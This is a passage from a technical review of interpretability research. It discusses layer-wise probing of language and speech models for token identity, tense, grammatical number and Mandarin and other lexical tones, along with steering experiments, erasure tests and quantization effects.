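Rizwan and colleagues ran 125,000 such tests on factual statements from CounterFact, and used 4,752 sets of image captions from SugarCrepe++. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place, but did poorly on captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed. In the base and instruction-tuned models, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers for averaged vectors, and stagnated or rose slowly for last-token vectors. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped in the middle layers, but those on clustering and reranking did not. The researchers suggest that the models suppress surface form before they have fully organised meaning.

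A low pass rate is ambiguous, though, because vectors that contained nothing about words or meaning would also fail most of the tests. If the three distances were random, the model would pass a third of the time. Adding distractors that share no words with the anchor would show how many of the failures come from word overlap.

The averaging could also produce a dip by itself. The average includes the first token, whose vector can be enormous in the middle layers. Suppose the first token's vector is (100, 0, 0) in every sentence. The anchor has eight more tokens at (0, 1, 0) and the paraphrase has six. The distractor also has eight, but one of them is at (0, 0, 1). The averages then point along these directions:

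| Sentence | Direction | Distance to anchor | Distance without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (100, 8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | (100, 6, 0) | 0.020 | 0 |
| Distractor | (100, 7, 1) | 0.014 | 0.142 |

With the first token included, the distractor is closer to the anchor only because it has the same length. Without that token, the model passes easily. A dominant first token would also explain why the entropy of a text's token vectors falls towards the middle layers, since this entropy is near zero when one direction dominates. But it can't explain everything, because Rizwan and colleagues found a similar valley in a model with full attention whose entropy stays roughly constant. The token probe also reads each position separately, so one huge vector at the start can't cause the probe's valley at the other positions.

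### Why the lexeme curves looked different

Much of the disagreement disappears when we look at individual models. These are Li and Subramani's accuracies for linear lexeme probes in English:

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.906 | 0.827 | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.609 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
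| Gemma 2 2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.755 | 0.808 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

In Gemma 2, accuracy falls, recovers, and then drops at the end, the same pattern that Rizwan and colleagues found for tokens. Accuracy is higher at 75% of the depth than at 50% in all ten of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models, but lower in the nine other English models. Averaging over models hides this difference, and Rizwan and colleagues tested only recent models.

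It's less clear what separates the two groups. The ten models with a recovery were trained on at least 2 trillion tokens and the other nine on at most 300 billion, but the groups also differ in architecture. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides a possible counterexample to the explanation based on training data. They probed Llama-2-7b, which was also trained on 2 trillion tokens, and found that on ordinary text the current token faded gradually through the layers. Li and Subramani could check whether the recovery develops during training, since they already have OLMo-2 checkpoints from throughout pretraining.

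The two studies also measured different things:

| | Rizwan and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Vocabulary item at the position | Dictionary word |
| Number of classes | About 128,000 in Llama 3.2 | 7,848 in English |
| Probe | One shared map, compared with fixed embeddings | Separate weights for each lexeme |
| Positions | Every token, including "the" and commas | Last token of each noun, verb or adjective |
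| Text | 50-token passages from Wikipedia | Sentences from Universal Dependencies |

These differences can have a large effect, as older results on BERT show. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used a linear map and cosine similarity, much like Rizwan and colleagues, and recovered 93% of input tokens from BERT's last layer. Li and Subramani's linear probe identified only 50.7% of lexemes there. The word form mostly determines the lexeme, so BERT's last layer can't have lost as much word identity as the lexeme probe suggests. The lexeme probe learns separate weights for each class from about five examples, while the linear map is shared across tokens and learns from all of them. Without a learned map, tokens in BERT stayed close to their input embeddings only up to layer 4 of 12, so most of the information in later layers could still be read linearly, but in other directions.

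Running both probes on the same vectors from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 6.9B would help identify what causes the valley. If the token probe's accuracy falls steadily in Pythia and dips in Gemma, the studies differ because they used different models. If it dips in both, the cause is the labels or the probe, and training each probe on the other's labels would show which.

### When a word replaces its last token

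Tokens are often an awkward unit for measuring how a model represents a word. Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Once the model has formed a representation of the whole word, keeping "astern" at the last position serves little purpose.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three tokens before the current one. At the last token of multi-token words and names such as "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. It dropped much less at the first and middle tokens of the same names. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model is forming a representation of the whole name or word.

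The loss of token information in early layers is a poor detector of words. "Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs" scored token sequences by how much token information disappeared between layers 1 and 9, and used the scores to identify likely vocabulary items in 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7b, about 45% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or named entities, but these included only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or entities.

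In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words into fragments, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the residual vector at the last fragment with every input embedding, without training a map, to see whether the closest embedding was that of the whole word. In Llama-2-7B, it rarely was in the first few layers. The rate rose to more than 80% by layer 15 of 32, then declined.

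Layer 15 is at 47% of the depth, in the middle of the range where Rizwan and colleagues found tokens hardest to read. If a token probe output "cats" there, it would be scored as an error, because the label is "ts". Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from words replacing their last tokens. This can't explain the whole drop, because most words in English Wikipedia text are single tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000 items. Reporting the probe's accuracy separately for whole words and fragments would show how much this replacement contributes.

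Kaplan and colleagues also traced how a multi-token word comes to be represented at its last token. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers. This attention then fell by up to 90%. MLP blocks then seem to supply the representation of the whole word. When the researchers split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word's embedding, retrieval of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

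A large drop is unsurprising here, because they used the same comparison with embeddings to choose the outputs and to score the result. Their test on capital cities avoids this problem. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, while removing those that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. So the model uses these outputs to answer the question.

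For words that have no token of their own, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last fragment's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. This worked best for vectors from layers 5 to 7, with a success rate of 64%. For about 23% of the words, the model failed with vectors from every layer. Since the model itself decodes the vector in this test, success shows that the vector identifies the word, but not that a linear probe could decode it.

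### How much of the vector does a feature account for?

Decoding accuracy doesn't measure how much of a vector a feature accounts for. In May 2026, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, proposed an encoding probe, which runs in the opposite direction. It uses ridge regression to predict the residual vector from known features of the text or speech, and measures what remains:

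unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

They then refit the probe without one group of features. The increase in unexplained variance is what that group contributes beyond all the others.

The four-word model from the first section shows how the two kinds of probe can disagree. Each of its vectors is

vector = tense × (1, −1) + lexeme × (1, 1)

where tense and lexeme are +1 or −1. Either feature accounts for half of the variance, so leaving out tense raises the unexplained variance from 0 to 0.5. If we shrink the tense part to a tenth of its size, a decoding probe can still read tense perfectly, but leaving it out now raises the unexplained variance only to 0.01.

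Shen and colleagues found real cases of this in wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model. A linear probe identified speakers with 94.5% balanced accuracy at its best layer, while a probe for phones (individual speech sounds) reached at most 70.3%. Yet phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity to the reconstruction. Fine-tuning the model to identify speakers made the contrast sharper. A probe could still decode phones from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but leaving out phonetic features barely changed the unexplained variance, while leaving out speaker identity raised it to nearly 1.

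The comparison between words and grammar used fastText, which represents each word by the same 100 numbers in every context. The grammatical features included part of speech, the word's role in the sentence and its depth in the syntax tree. In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing the word vectors from the regression increased the unexplained variance more than removing the grammatical features did. Removing the grammatical features still increased it, so grammar explained some variance that the word vectors did not.

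The larger contribution of words is less convincing because it depends on how many numbers represent each word. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 numbers in wav2vec2, the words' contribution fell to 57% of its original size on average, and with ten numbers it fell to 29%. They therefore recommend comparing the same feature across models rather than different features within one model. Even when a feature explains a lot of variance, this doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers can depend on a direction along which the vectors hardly vary.

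An encoding probe could still help explain the token valley. A token may become harder to read because later blocks cancel its embedding, or because they add enough other information to obscure it. To distinguish these cases, the probe could include the token's input embedding as a feature and measure how much variance it explains in absolute terms, rather than as a share of the total. That amount would fall in the first case and stay about the same in the second.

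## Tense in words and in sentences

Li and Subramani's linear probes identified inflection with about 90 to 100% accuracy at nearly every depth in 25 language models. But these probes were applied to the verb itself, whose ending often marks its tense. Tense can also be a property of a whole sentence, or of a verb that the model has not yet written. These cases require different computations, so there is no single layer at which tense becomes readable.

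### Three things a tense probe can read

| What the probe reads | Example | Position of the probe | Earliest possible depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb form | "She walked" | "walked" | Embedding |
| Sentence tense | "She walked home." | The full stop | Layer 1 |
| Next-verb tense | "In 1960 there" | "there" | Layer 1 |

These depths are only lower limits. A probe can read the verb form from the embedding only if the token at that position includes the ending, and it can't do so for "put", which is the same in the past and the present. A full stop has the same embedding in every sentence, so a probe can read tense there only after attention has brought in information from the verb. In a decoder, where tokens can't attend to later ones, the verb must also come before the probed position. For next-verb tense, attention has to bring the year to "there", and the model must also treat 1960 as past,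 so we should expect this tense to appear later than layer 1.

A probe that uses the sum or average of all the token vectors in a sentence can read the sentence's tense even at the embedding layer, because the verb's vector is included.

### An older test on whole sentences

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of sentence tense that later studies reused. The sentences came from books and were 5 to 28 words long, and a parser labelled each main verb as past or present. The test used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each tense. No main-verb form appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising verbs.

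It could still succeed by using the tense of the other verbs, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. Averaging fixed word vectors, which ignores word order and context, gave 89.1% accuracy.

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) ran the test on each of BERT's 12 layers, probing the special token that BERT places before every text. The last column shows a different test, in which the probe must identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contains.

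| Layer | Tense (%) | Tense, untrained BERT (%) | Word content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.2 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 62.4 | 69.8 |
| 6 | 89.8 | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| 11 | 89.9 | 62.1 | 42.8 |
| 12 | 89.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 |

The special token has the same embedding in every sentence, so before layer 1 a probe could only guess, with 50% accuracy. After layer 1, accuracy was 82.2%. Jawahar and colleagues count tense among the semantic features and conclude that BERT represents such features in its top layers. Tense doesn't fit this well, since accuracy reached 89.5% at layer 5 and hardly changed after that. Accuracy on word content, by contrast, fell after layer 4. This difference between tense and word content resembles the one between inflection and lexemes, and the comparison has the same weakness, because tense has 2 classes and word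 content has 1,000.

BERT's best layer beat the averaged word vectors by only 0.9 points, so the test is weak evidence of whether BERT can find the main verb. The labels are also noisy. One of the researchers who built the test checked 200 sentences and agreed with the parser's labels on 85% of them. The sample is small, so the true figure could be about five points higher or lower. But if it is close to 85%, a probe that scores 90% must be reproducing some of the parser's mistakes.

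### Tense and aspect in Llama and Qwen

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues studied tense together with aspect, which describes how an event unfolds in time. English has four aspects: simple ("she drives"), progressive ("she is driving"), perfect ("she has driven") and perfect progressive ("she has been driving"). Each combines with past, present or future tense, for 12 combinations in total.

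The researchers collected 692 sentences, mostly news text, with one verb each, and had GPT-4o write more examples of the rare combinations, for a total of 1,543 sentences. They tested on 281 sentences from a separate benchmark. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, they added up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, divided the sum by the square root of the number of tokens, and trained linear probes on the result.

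The F1 score, which combines how many cases a probe finds with how often it is right, was already above 0.9 at the embedding for both tense and aspect. At the best layer, it reached 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models. For the 12 combinations of tense and aspect, it improved more over the embedding, reaching 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

The high score at the embedding shows only that the words in a sentence identify its tense. "Will" marks the future, for example, and "has been driving" is enough to identify its own tense and aspect. Every sentence also had only one verb, so the probe never had to identify the main verb. When Klerings and colleagues probed only the final token, the scores were slightly lower and were good only in the earlier middle layers. This is a better test of sentence tense, because the information has to reach the final token from other tokens.

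*SLAM* (2026) also found a difference in depth between word forms and tense. It scored 104 linguistic contrasts at every layer of two models. Scores for contrasts in word structure were highest in the first seven or eight layers. Contrasts in tense, aspect and mood tended to peak at layers 13 and 14 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and anywhere from layer 9 to layer 22 in the 9-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with the high scores at the embedding, because a feature can be readable before the layer where its score peaks.

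### Steering the tense of generated text

Klerings and colleagues also computed a direction for each tense and aspect and used it to steer the models' output. At every generation step, they added α times the direction to the latest token's vector at one layer. They then gave the finished text to the unsteered model and applied their probes. This is a stricter test than probing the altered vectors themselves, as Li and Subramani did, because the steering has to change the generated words.

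When the prompt asked for any sentence, steering produced the target tense in well-formed text 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%. Every unsteered sentence already has some tense, so some would match the target without steering. If the score averages over all three target tenses, unsteered sentences would match about a third of the time.

Two harder tasks excluded sentences that already had the target property. In one, the model saw two examples of repetition and then had to repeat a sentence. In the other, it saw two examples of a change in tense or aspect and then had to make the same change to a sentence. The best result was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models. All of these figures come from the best layer and strength found in a search over many settings, so a setting chosen in advance would probably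 do worse.

Steering tense worked best at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama (about 34 to 41% of the depth), but at layers 20 to 24 of 28 in Qwen (about 71 to 86%). Tense was almost perfectly readable in both models, so we can't use readability to choose where to steer. Qwen also needed a much larger α, usually 100 to 250 compared with 5 to 25 in Llama, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's longer residual vectors.

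The position in the text mattered too. These are Llama's outputs when the researchers steered towards the past:

| Where they added the direction | Task: repeat "It is snowing." | Task: put "It was snowing." in the present |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
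| Generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Latest token at every step | It was a day… | It was a year… |

Steering worked best just before the verb, because by the time the verb is generated the model has already written "is". The comparison covers only two tenses and three examples per task, but it suggests that the direction affects the tense of the next verb, even though the researchers computed it from whole sentences.

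### What else changes

Steering often changed the topic as well as the tense. When asked for a random sentence without steering, Llama wrote about the sun shining. Steered towards the future tense, it wrote about going to the store to buy milk, and steered towards the present tense, it introduced itself as a 25-year-old man studying in the United States. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that is close to 1 for near-identical texts, averaged 0.56 between steered and unsteered random sentences. It averaged 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for changing the tense or aspect, where the examples constrained the output.

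Even a small edit can change the meaning of a sentence. When Llama had to repeat "He has thought about this", steering towards the past gave "He had not thought about anything else". This output has the right tense and the same aspect, so a score based only on those would count it as a complete success. Other outputs lacked a verb or were repetitive, and the researchers counted these as failures.

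The directions for tense and aspect were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. Klerings and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent tense and aspect independently, but two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in size. Steering one property also often changed the other. On average, fewer than half of the outputs were well-formed, had the target property and kept the other property unchanged.

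### A test set without the shortcuts

A tense probe can score well by using spelling, time words or other verbs. The "-ed" ending is an imperfect sign of the past tense, since it also appears in "tired" and is missing from "went". "She has walked home" is in the present perfect, although "walked" looks like the past tense. "Yesterday" usually accompanies the past tense, so a probe could rely on that word instead of the verb. In "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", the verb is in the present tense but the event is in the future, so researchers also have to decide whether the label refers to the verb's grammatical tense or the time of the event.

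Results on grammatical number show how much such shortcuts can matter. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb and trained a probe at its position to predict whether it should be singular or plural. At layer 1, the probe was right 90.9% of the time when no noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, but only 40.4% of the time when one did. The probe was therefore probably relying on the nearest noun. By layer 8, accuracy was 95.7% without such a noun and 75.7% with one.

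A tense test could use sentences like these:

| Sentence | Main verb | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The woman who walked sings. | Present | Counting words |
| The woman who sings walked. | Past | Counting words |
| The winner went home. | Past | The "-ed" ending |
| Yesterday's winner sings. | Present | Time words |
| When the bell rang, they put the books away. | Past | The verb's form |
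| When the bell rings, they put the books away. | Present | The verb's form |

The first two sentences contain the same words but have opposite labels, so any method that ignores word order must get one of them wrong. In the last two, "put" has the same embedding, so a probe at that word can do no better than chance at depth 0. If its accuracy rises at later layers, the model must have added tense information from the context. Because the cue here is another verb, a probe trained on these sentences could learn to detect "rang" rather than the tense of "put". The probe should therefore be trained on other kinds of cue, such as "last night" and "every night", and then tested on these sentences.

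The training and test sets should also have no lexemes in common. Conneau and colleagues put each form of the main verb in only one set, but "walks" could still be in one and "walked" in the other. Results for regular verbs, irregular verbs and forms like "put" should be reported separately, because the regular verbs would otherwise dominate the average.

Some evidence suggests that models do more than detect "-ed". *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) split the vectors of Llama-3-8B and the multilingual model Aya-23 into simpler features. Some past-tense features were influential in many languages. Since languages spell their past tenses differently, English spelling can't explain those features.

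### Testing use: grammatical number in BERT

Even with a perfect test set, a probe can only show that tense is decodable, so testing whether the model uses tense requires intervening on the model. Researchers can correct a feature as well as erase it. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), if changing a vector so that the probe gives the right answer improves the model's performance, the wrong value was contributing to the model's errors.

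Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, provide a good model for testing use:

1. They chose a task that requires the feature. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go", so it needs the number of "boy".
2. At each layer, they trained linear probes for number on nouns, on verbs and on masked verbs.
3. They erased number with the procedure from *Amnesic Probing*, removing one probe's direction θ at a time.
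4. They ran BERT's remaining layers on the altered vectors and measured how often it still preferred the right verb.

Each erasure multiplies the vector by

P = I − θθ' / |θ|²

In the four-word model, the tense direction is θ = (1, −1). Erasing it removes the tense but keeps the lexeme, since "walk" (0, 2) and "walked" (2, 0) both become (1, 1), and "jump" and "jumped" both become (−1, −1).

A probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer of BERT, but erasing it at the noun harmed agreement only up to layer 8 of 12. Erasing it at the masked verb did harm only after layer 9. So BERT moves the information from the noun to the verb, and after that the noun's number is still readable but no longer needed for agreement.

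Erasing the verb directions from a noun did no harm, nor did erasing the noun directions from a masked verb. This control showed that the damage didn't come from merely removing some directions. A probe trained on one word class can therefore find a direction that the model doesn't use for another class.

Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention to see how the information moved. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the masked verb from attending to the noun, but by up to 40 points when they stopped every token from attending to it. This larger drop was greatest when they blocked attention from layer 2 to layer 8. Much of the information therefore travels through other words.

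*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found something similar in Pythia-70M, a small decoder. After "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb such as "are". Removing the plural features from "men" made it produce a singular verb instead. Singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and uses singular as the default. Results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b were similar. Pythia also had features on plural nouns that did not affect the verb, so they were readable but unused in this task.

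### A direction that sets the next verb's tense

The closest equivalent for tense is *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will" after prompts such as "In 1960 there". In 13 base models, the year at which the past tense stopped being more likely was, on average, within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

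They then looked for a direction v of length 1 in OLMo2-7B that determines this choice. As in the birth-year experiment on Llama-2-7B, they copied the component along v from one prompt's vector into another's, here between prompts with different years:

new h = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v

If v carries the tense that goes with the year, the model should now continue the base prompt in the source prompt's tense. The direction v was trained on 20,480 pairs and tested on 1,024 others. At the last token of the year, it worked from layer 4 to layer 22 of 32, or about 13 to 69% of the depth.

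The swap changes the model's prediction, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction. With a random direction, the swap succeeded only in the 14% of pairs where both prompts already had the same tense. The direction also isn't tied to particular output tokens, because it worked up to 74% of the time when the prompt and the expected verbs were in capitals.

Two of the other controls are less convincing. Swapping in vectors from phrases such as "In summary there" rarely changed the past to the present. Swapping in numbers from arithmetic problems gave the expected tense over 90% of the time in early layers. van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the direction is specific to numbers that look like years. But the arithmetic numbers were all between 1066 and 2001, so the expected tense was always the past. The results would be the same if everything except a future year led to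 the past tense. Including numbers such as 2350 in the arithmetic problems would settle this.

To find where the model determines the tense, they also zeroed the outputs of attention blocks or MLPs, five neighbouring layers at a time. This affected the tense most in early layers at the year and in late layers at the final token, a pattern similar to the way grammatical number moves from noun to verb in BERT.

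The direction accounts for only one way of choosing a tense. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", smaller and larger OLMo2 models preferred the past tense even for events after their training data ended. When told the current year, a version of OLMo2-1B stated it correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its switch in verb tense moved to the right year for only 1.7%. The model seems to have learned from its training text which tense goes with which year, rather than comparing the year with the present.

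In a test with other verbs, van Adrichem and colleagues left out "read" and "hit", whose past and present forms are identical. That makes sense when the output has to reveal the tense, but it leaves the hardest verb forms untested.

### Erasing the tense of a verb

None of these studies erased the tense of a verb in the text and checked whether a later word changed. Such a test needs a task where grammar requires the tenses to match, such as completing tag questions. "The children walked home" takes "didn't they?", while "The children walk home" takes "don't they?". A prompt like "She opened the door and" wouldn't work, because the next verb could be in another tense.

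A researcher could erase tense at "walked", one layer at a time, and measure whether the model still prefers "didn't" to "don't" after the comma. Erasing it at the comma would show when the information arrives there. Random directions and directions from the other position would serve as controls, as in BERT. The test should also run both from past to present and from present to past, since one tense may be the default, as singular seems to be in Pythia. If erasing tense at the verb did harm only in the lower layers, inflection probes that are accurate in higher layers would be detecting information that the model no longer needs at that position, at least for this task.

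## Tone in speech models and in text models

"Tone" has two unrelated meanings. Lexical tone is pitch that distinguishes one word from another, as in Mandarin. Emotional tone is the feeling or attitude that a text conveys. Researchers probe for lexical tone mainly in models that process speech. They can also probe for emotional tone in text models, because words alone can convey a feeling.

### From sound to layers

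The Mandarin syllable "ma" can mean "mother", "hemp", "horse" or "scold", depending on its tone. Tone 1 is high and level, Tone 2 rises, Tone 3 is low and dips, and Tone 4 falls. Some unstressed syllables have a neutral tone. The main cue to tone is the fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners hear as pitch.

Neighbouring syllables change how a tone sounds. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) explains that Tone 3 starts higher after a tone that ends high, which makes it more like Tone 4. Speakers also change the first of two consecutive Tone 3 syllables to Tone 2. Researchers often label tones from a standard transcription that ignores this change, so some labels don't match the sound.

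Many of these studies use wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. In the basic versions of these models, according to *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), a convolutional network turns the audio into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and 12 transformer layers then process these vectors. This network slides small filters along the sound wave, so each vector covers only a short stretch of sound. Researchers refer to the network's output as layer 0.

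Both models learn from recordings without transcripts. Training hides some of the vectors from the transformer. For each hidden vector, wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the true content from a set of alternatives, while HuBERT has to predict which group of similar sounds it belongs to. A syllable lasts about ten vectors on average, so a single layer-0 vector can't contain the whole rise or fall of a tone. Attention in the transformer layers can combine information from earlier and later parts of the recording.

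### Mandarin and Vietnamese

Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, averaged the vectors within each syllable and trained ridge probes to predict its tone. They tested wav2vec 2.0 models trained on Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese, English and French. No sequence of consonants and vowels appeared in both the training and the test data. If "ma" was in the test set, the training set did not contain "ma" with any tone. Otherwise, a probe could use the consonants and vowels to predict the syllable's most common tone.

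The three baselines for Mandarin were the F0 curve (21 numbers), a description of the sound spectrum (840 numbers), and the vectors of a BERT model trained on Chinese text. Every layer of every speech model beat all three, even in the models trained only on English or French. BERT did worst. The F0 baseline is fairly weak, though, because one speaker's high tone can be lower than another's low tone, and a linear probe on raw pitch can't easily correct for this.

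Tone accuracy increased in the higher layers of the models trained on tonal languages but dropped substantially in the final layers of the English and French models. Fine-tuning for speech recognition improved tone accuracy in the Mandarin model but reduced it in the English one. This makes sense because Mandarin transcripts, unlike English transcripts, often depend on tone to select the right character. On Vietnamese, the Mandarin model did about as well as the English one, so training on one tonal language doesn't always help with another. This may be because Vietnamese tones also depend on voice quality, such as creakiness.

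In *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, De la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024) compared English and Mandarin versions of wav2vec 2.0. They probed each 20-millisecond vector separately and tested on speakers who weren't in the probe's training data. In the Mandarin model, tone was most readable at layer 8 of 12, which they describe as the middle third of the network. Fine-tuning for speech recognition moved the peak to layer 10. In the English model, accuracy peaked earlier and then declined steeply. The two models had similar accuracy at layer 0, so the advantage of Mandarin training came from the transformer layers.

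They also trained a linear probe to predict F0. It was least accurate at layer 7, just before the peak for tone, so more accurate pitch tracking doesn't explain why tone becomes more readable. Some of the improvement could come from recognising words, since they separated speakers, but not vocabulary, between the training and test data. Word recognition probably isn't the whole explanation, because Shen, Watkins and colleagues prevented that shortcut and still saw accuracy rise in the higher layers.

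Later studies found a similar pattern in other languages. *Tone recognition in low-resource languages of North-East India* (2025) reports the best results in the middle layers for Angami, Ao and Mizo. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), the advantage of training on the test language also appeared in the middle layers. The study's probes almost always identified tones less accurately than individual speech sounds, although there are far fewer tones to choose from.

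### A readable tone is not a fixed category

Kirby and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish Tone 3 from Tone 4 in two Mandarin models, one of them fine-tuned for speech recognition. Guessing would be 50% accurate, while the probes' accuracy rose from 82% at layer 0 to as much as 99% in the higher transformer layers.

A further test of the probes used altered recordings in which the pitch changed in 14 steps from a clear Tone 4 to a clear Tone 3. Human listeners switch from hearing Tone 4 to hearing Tone 3 partway through these steps. They switch earlier after a syllable that ends high, which corrects for that syllable's effect. The probes showed some of this correction, most clearly at layer 8 of the fine-tuned model. But when the same syllables had no syllable before them, the probes didn't show the expected switch at any layer. On the fine-tuned model's vectors, they mostly predicted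 Tone 4 whatever the pitch.

This failure may come partly from the test, because the probes were trained on syllables in whole sentences and then tested on isolated ones. Still, 99% accuracy on ordinary speech doesn't mean that the model has a category for Tone 3 that works in any context. Training a probe on isolated syllables would show whether their vectors lack the tone or encode it in a different direction.

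### How much sound does a tone need?

*How Far Do SSL Speech Models Listen for Tone?* (Kim, Um and Kim, November 2025) extended this work to Burmese, Thai, Lao and Vietnamese. Kim, Um and Kim first trained a linear classifier on ordinary sound features, without a speech model, using windows of 20 to 300 milliseconds. Windows of about 100 milliseconds worked best for Burmese and Thai, and about 180 milliseconds for Lao and Vietnamese.

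They then trained linear probes at each layer of several speech models, mainly XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0 with 24 transformer layers. Each probe predicted the tone from a single vector at the middle of the syllable. The probes' macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common tones equally, usually peaked in the middle to high layers.

To see which parts of the recording the probe's answer depended on, they took the derivative of its score for the correct tone, z, with respect to the sound x at each moment t, and squared it:

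E(t) = (∂z/∂x_t)²

The average distance from the middle of the tone, weighted by this sensitivity, is

radius = (sum over t of |t − t_mid| × E(t)) / (sum over t of E(t))

A small radius means that the answer depends mostly on sound near the middle of the tone. In models fine-tuned to transcribe the language being tested, sensitivity was more concentrated for Burmese and Thai than for Lao and Vietnamese, which is consistent with the window lengths. The radius is not directly comparable to the window length. Uniform sensitivity across a 100-millisecond window gives a radius of only 25 milliseconds, so the order of the languages is more informative than any match in milliseconds.

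Fine-tuning on transcription in the target language gave the highest probe scores, followed by transcription in Mandarin and then English. Fine-tuning on emotion, gender or speaker recognition brought almost no improvement over the original model, and the sensitivity spread too widely. Training for emotion recognition helped little even though it depends on pitch, as lexical tone does.

### Tone disappears in discrete speech units

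Many speech systems convert these vectors into discrete units so that a language model can treat speech like text. The usual method is K-means clustering, which finds K typical vectors, called centroids, and replaces every vector with the nearest centroid.

Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, measured what this does to tone in Mandarin and in Yorùbá, a West African language with mainly level tones. They took vectors from HuBERT models suited to each language and probed the vowels before and after the conversion. These are the F1 scores with 500 units in total:

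| Representation | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| K-means | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| K-means on averaged vectors | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Two rounds of K-means | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

K-means clustering barely changed the vowel score but lowered the Mandarin tone score by 24 points. Increasing the number of units from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87, and even 10,000 units didn't restore the original score. The probes for sequences of vectors were small recurrent networks, so the 0.94 score isn't evidence that tone is linearly decodable. The probes for averaged vectors were linear.

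This is probably because vowels account for much more of the variation in the vectors than tones do. Suppose two vowels lie at +10 and −10 on one coordinate, and two tones at +1 and −1 on another. K-means with two clusters could group the four combinations by vowel, with a squared error of 1 per vector, or by tone, with an error of 100. Because K-means minimizes squared error, it groups them by vowel, and the cluster labels don't record the tone. A linear probe on the original vectors would read both vowel and tone perfectly.

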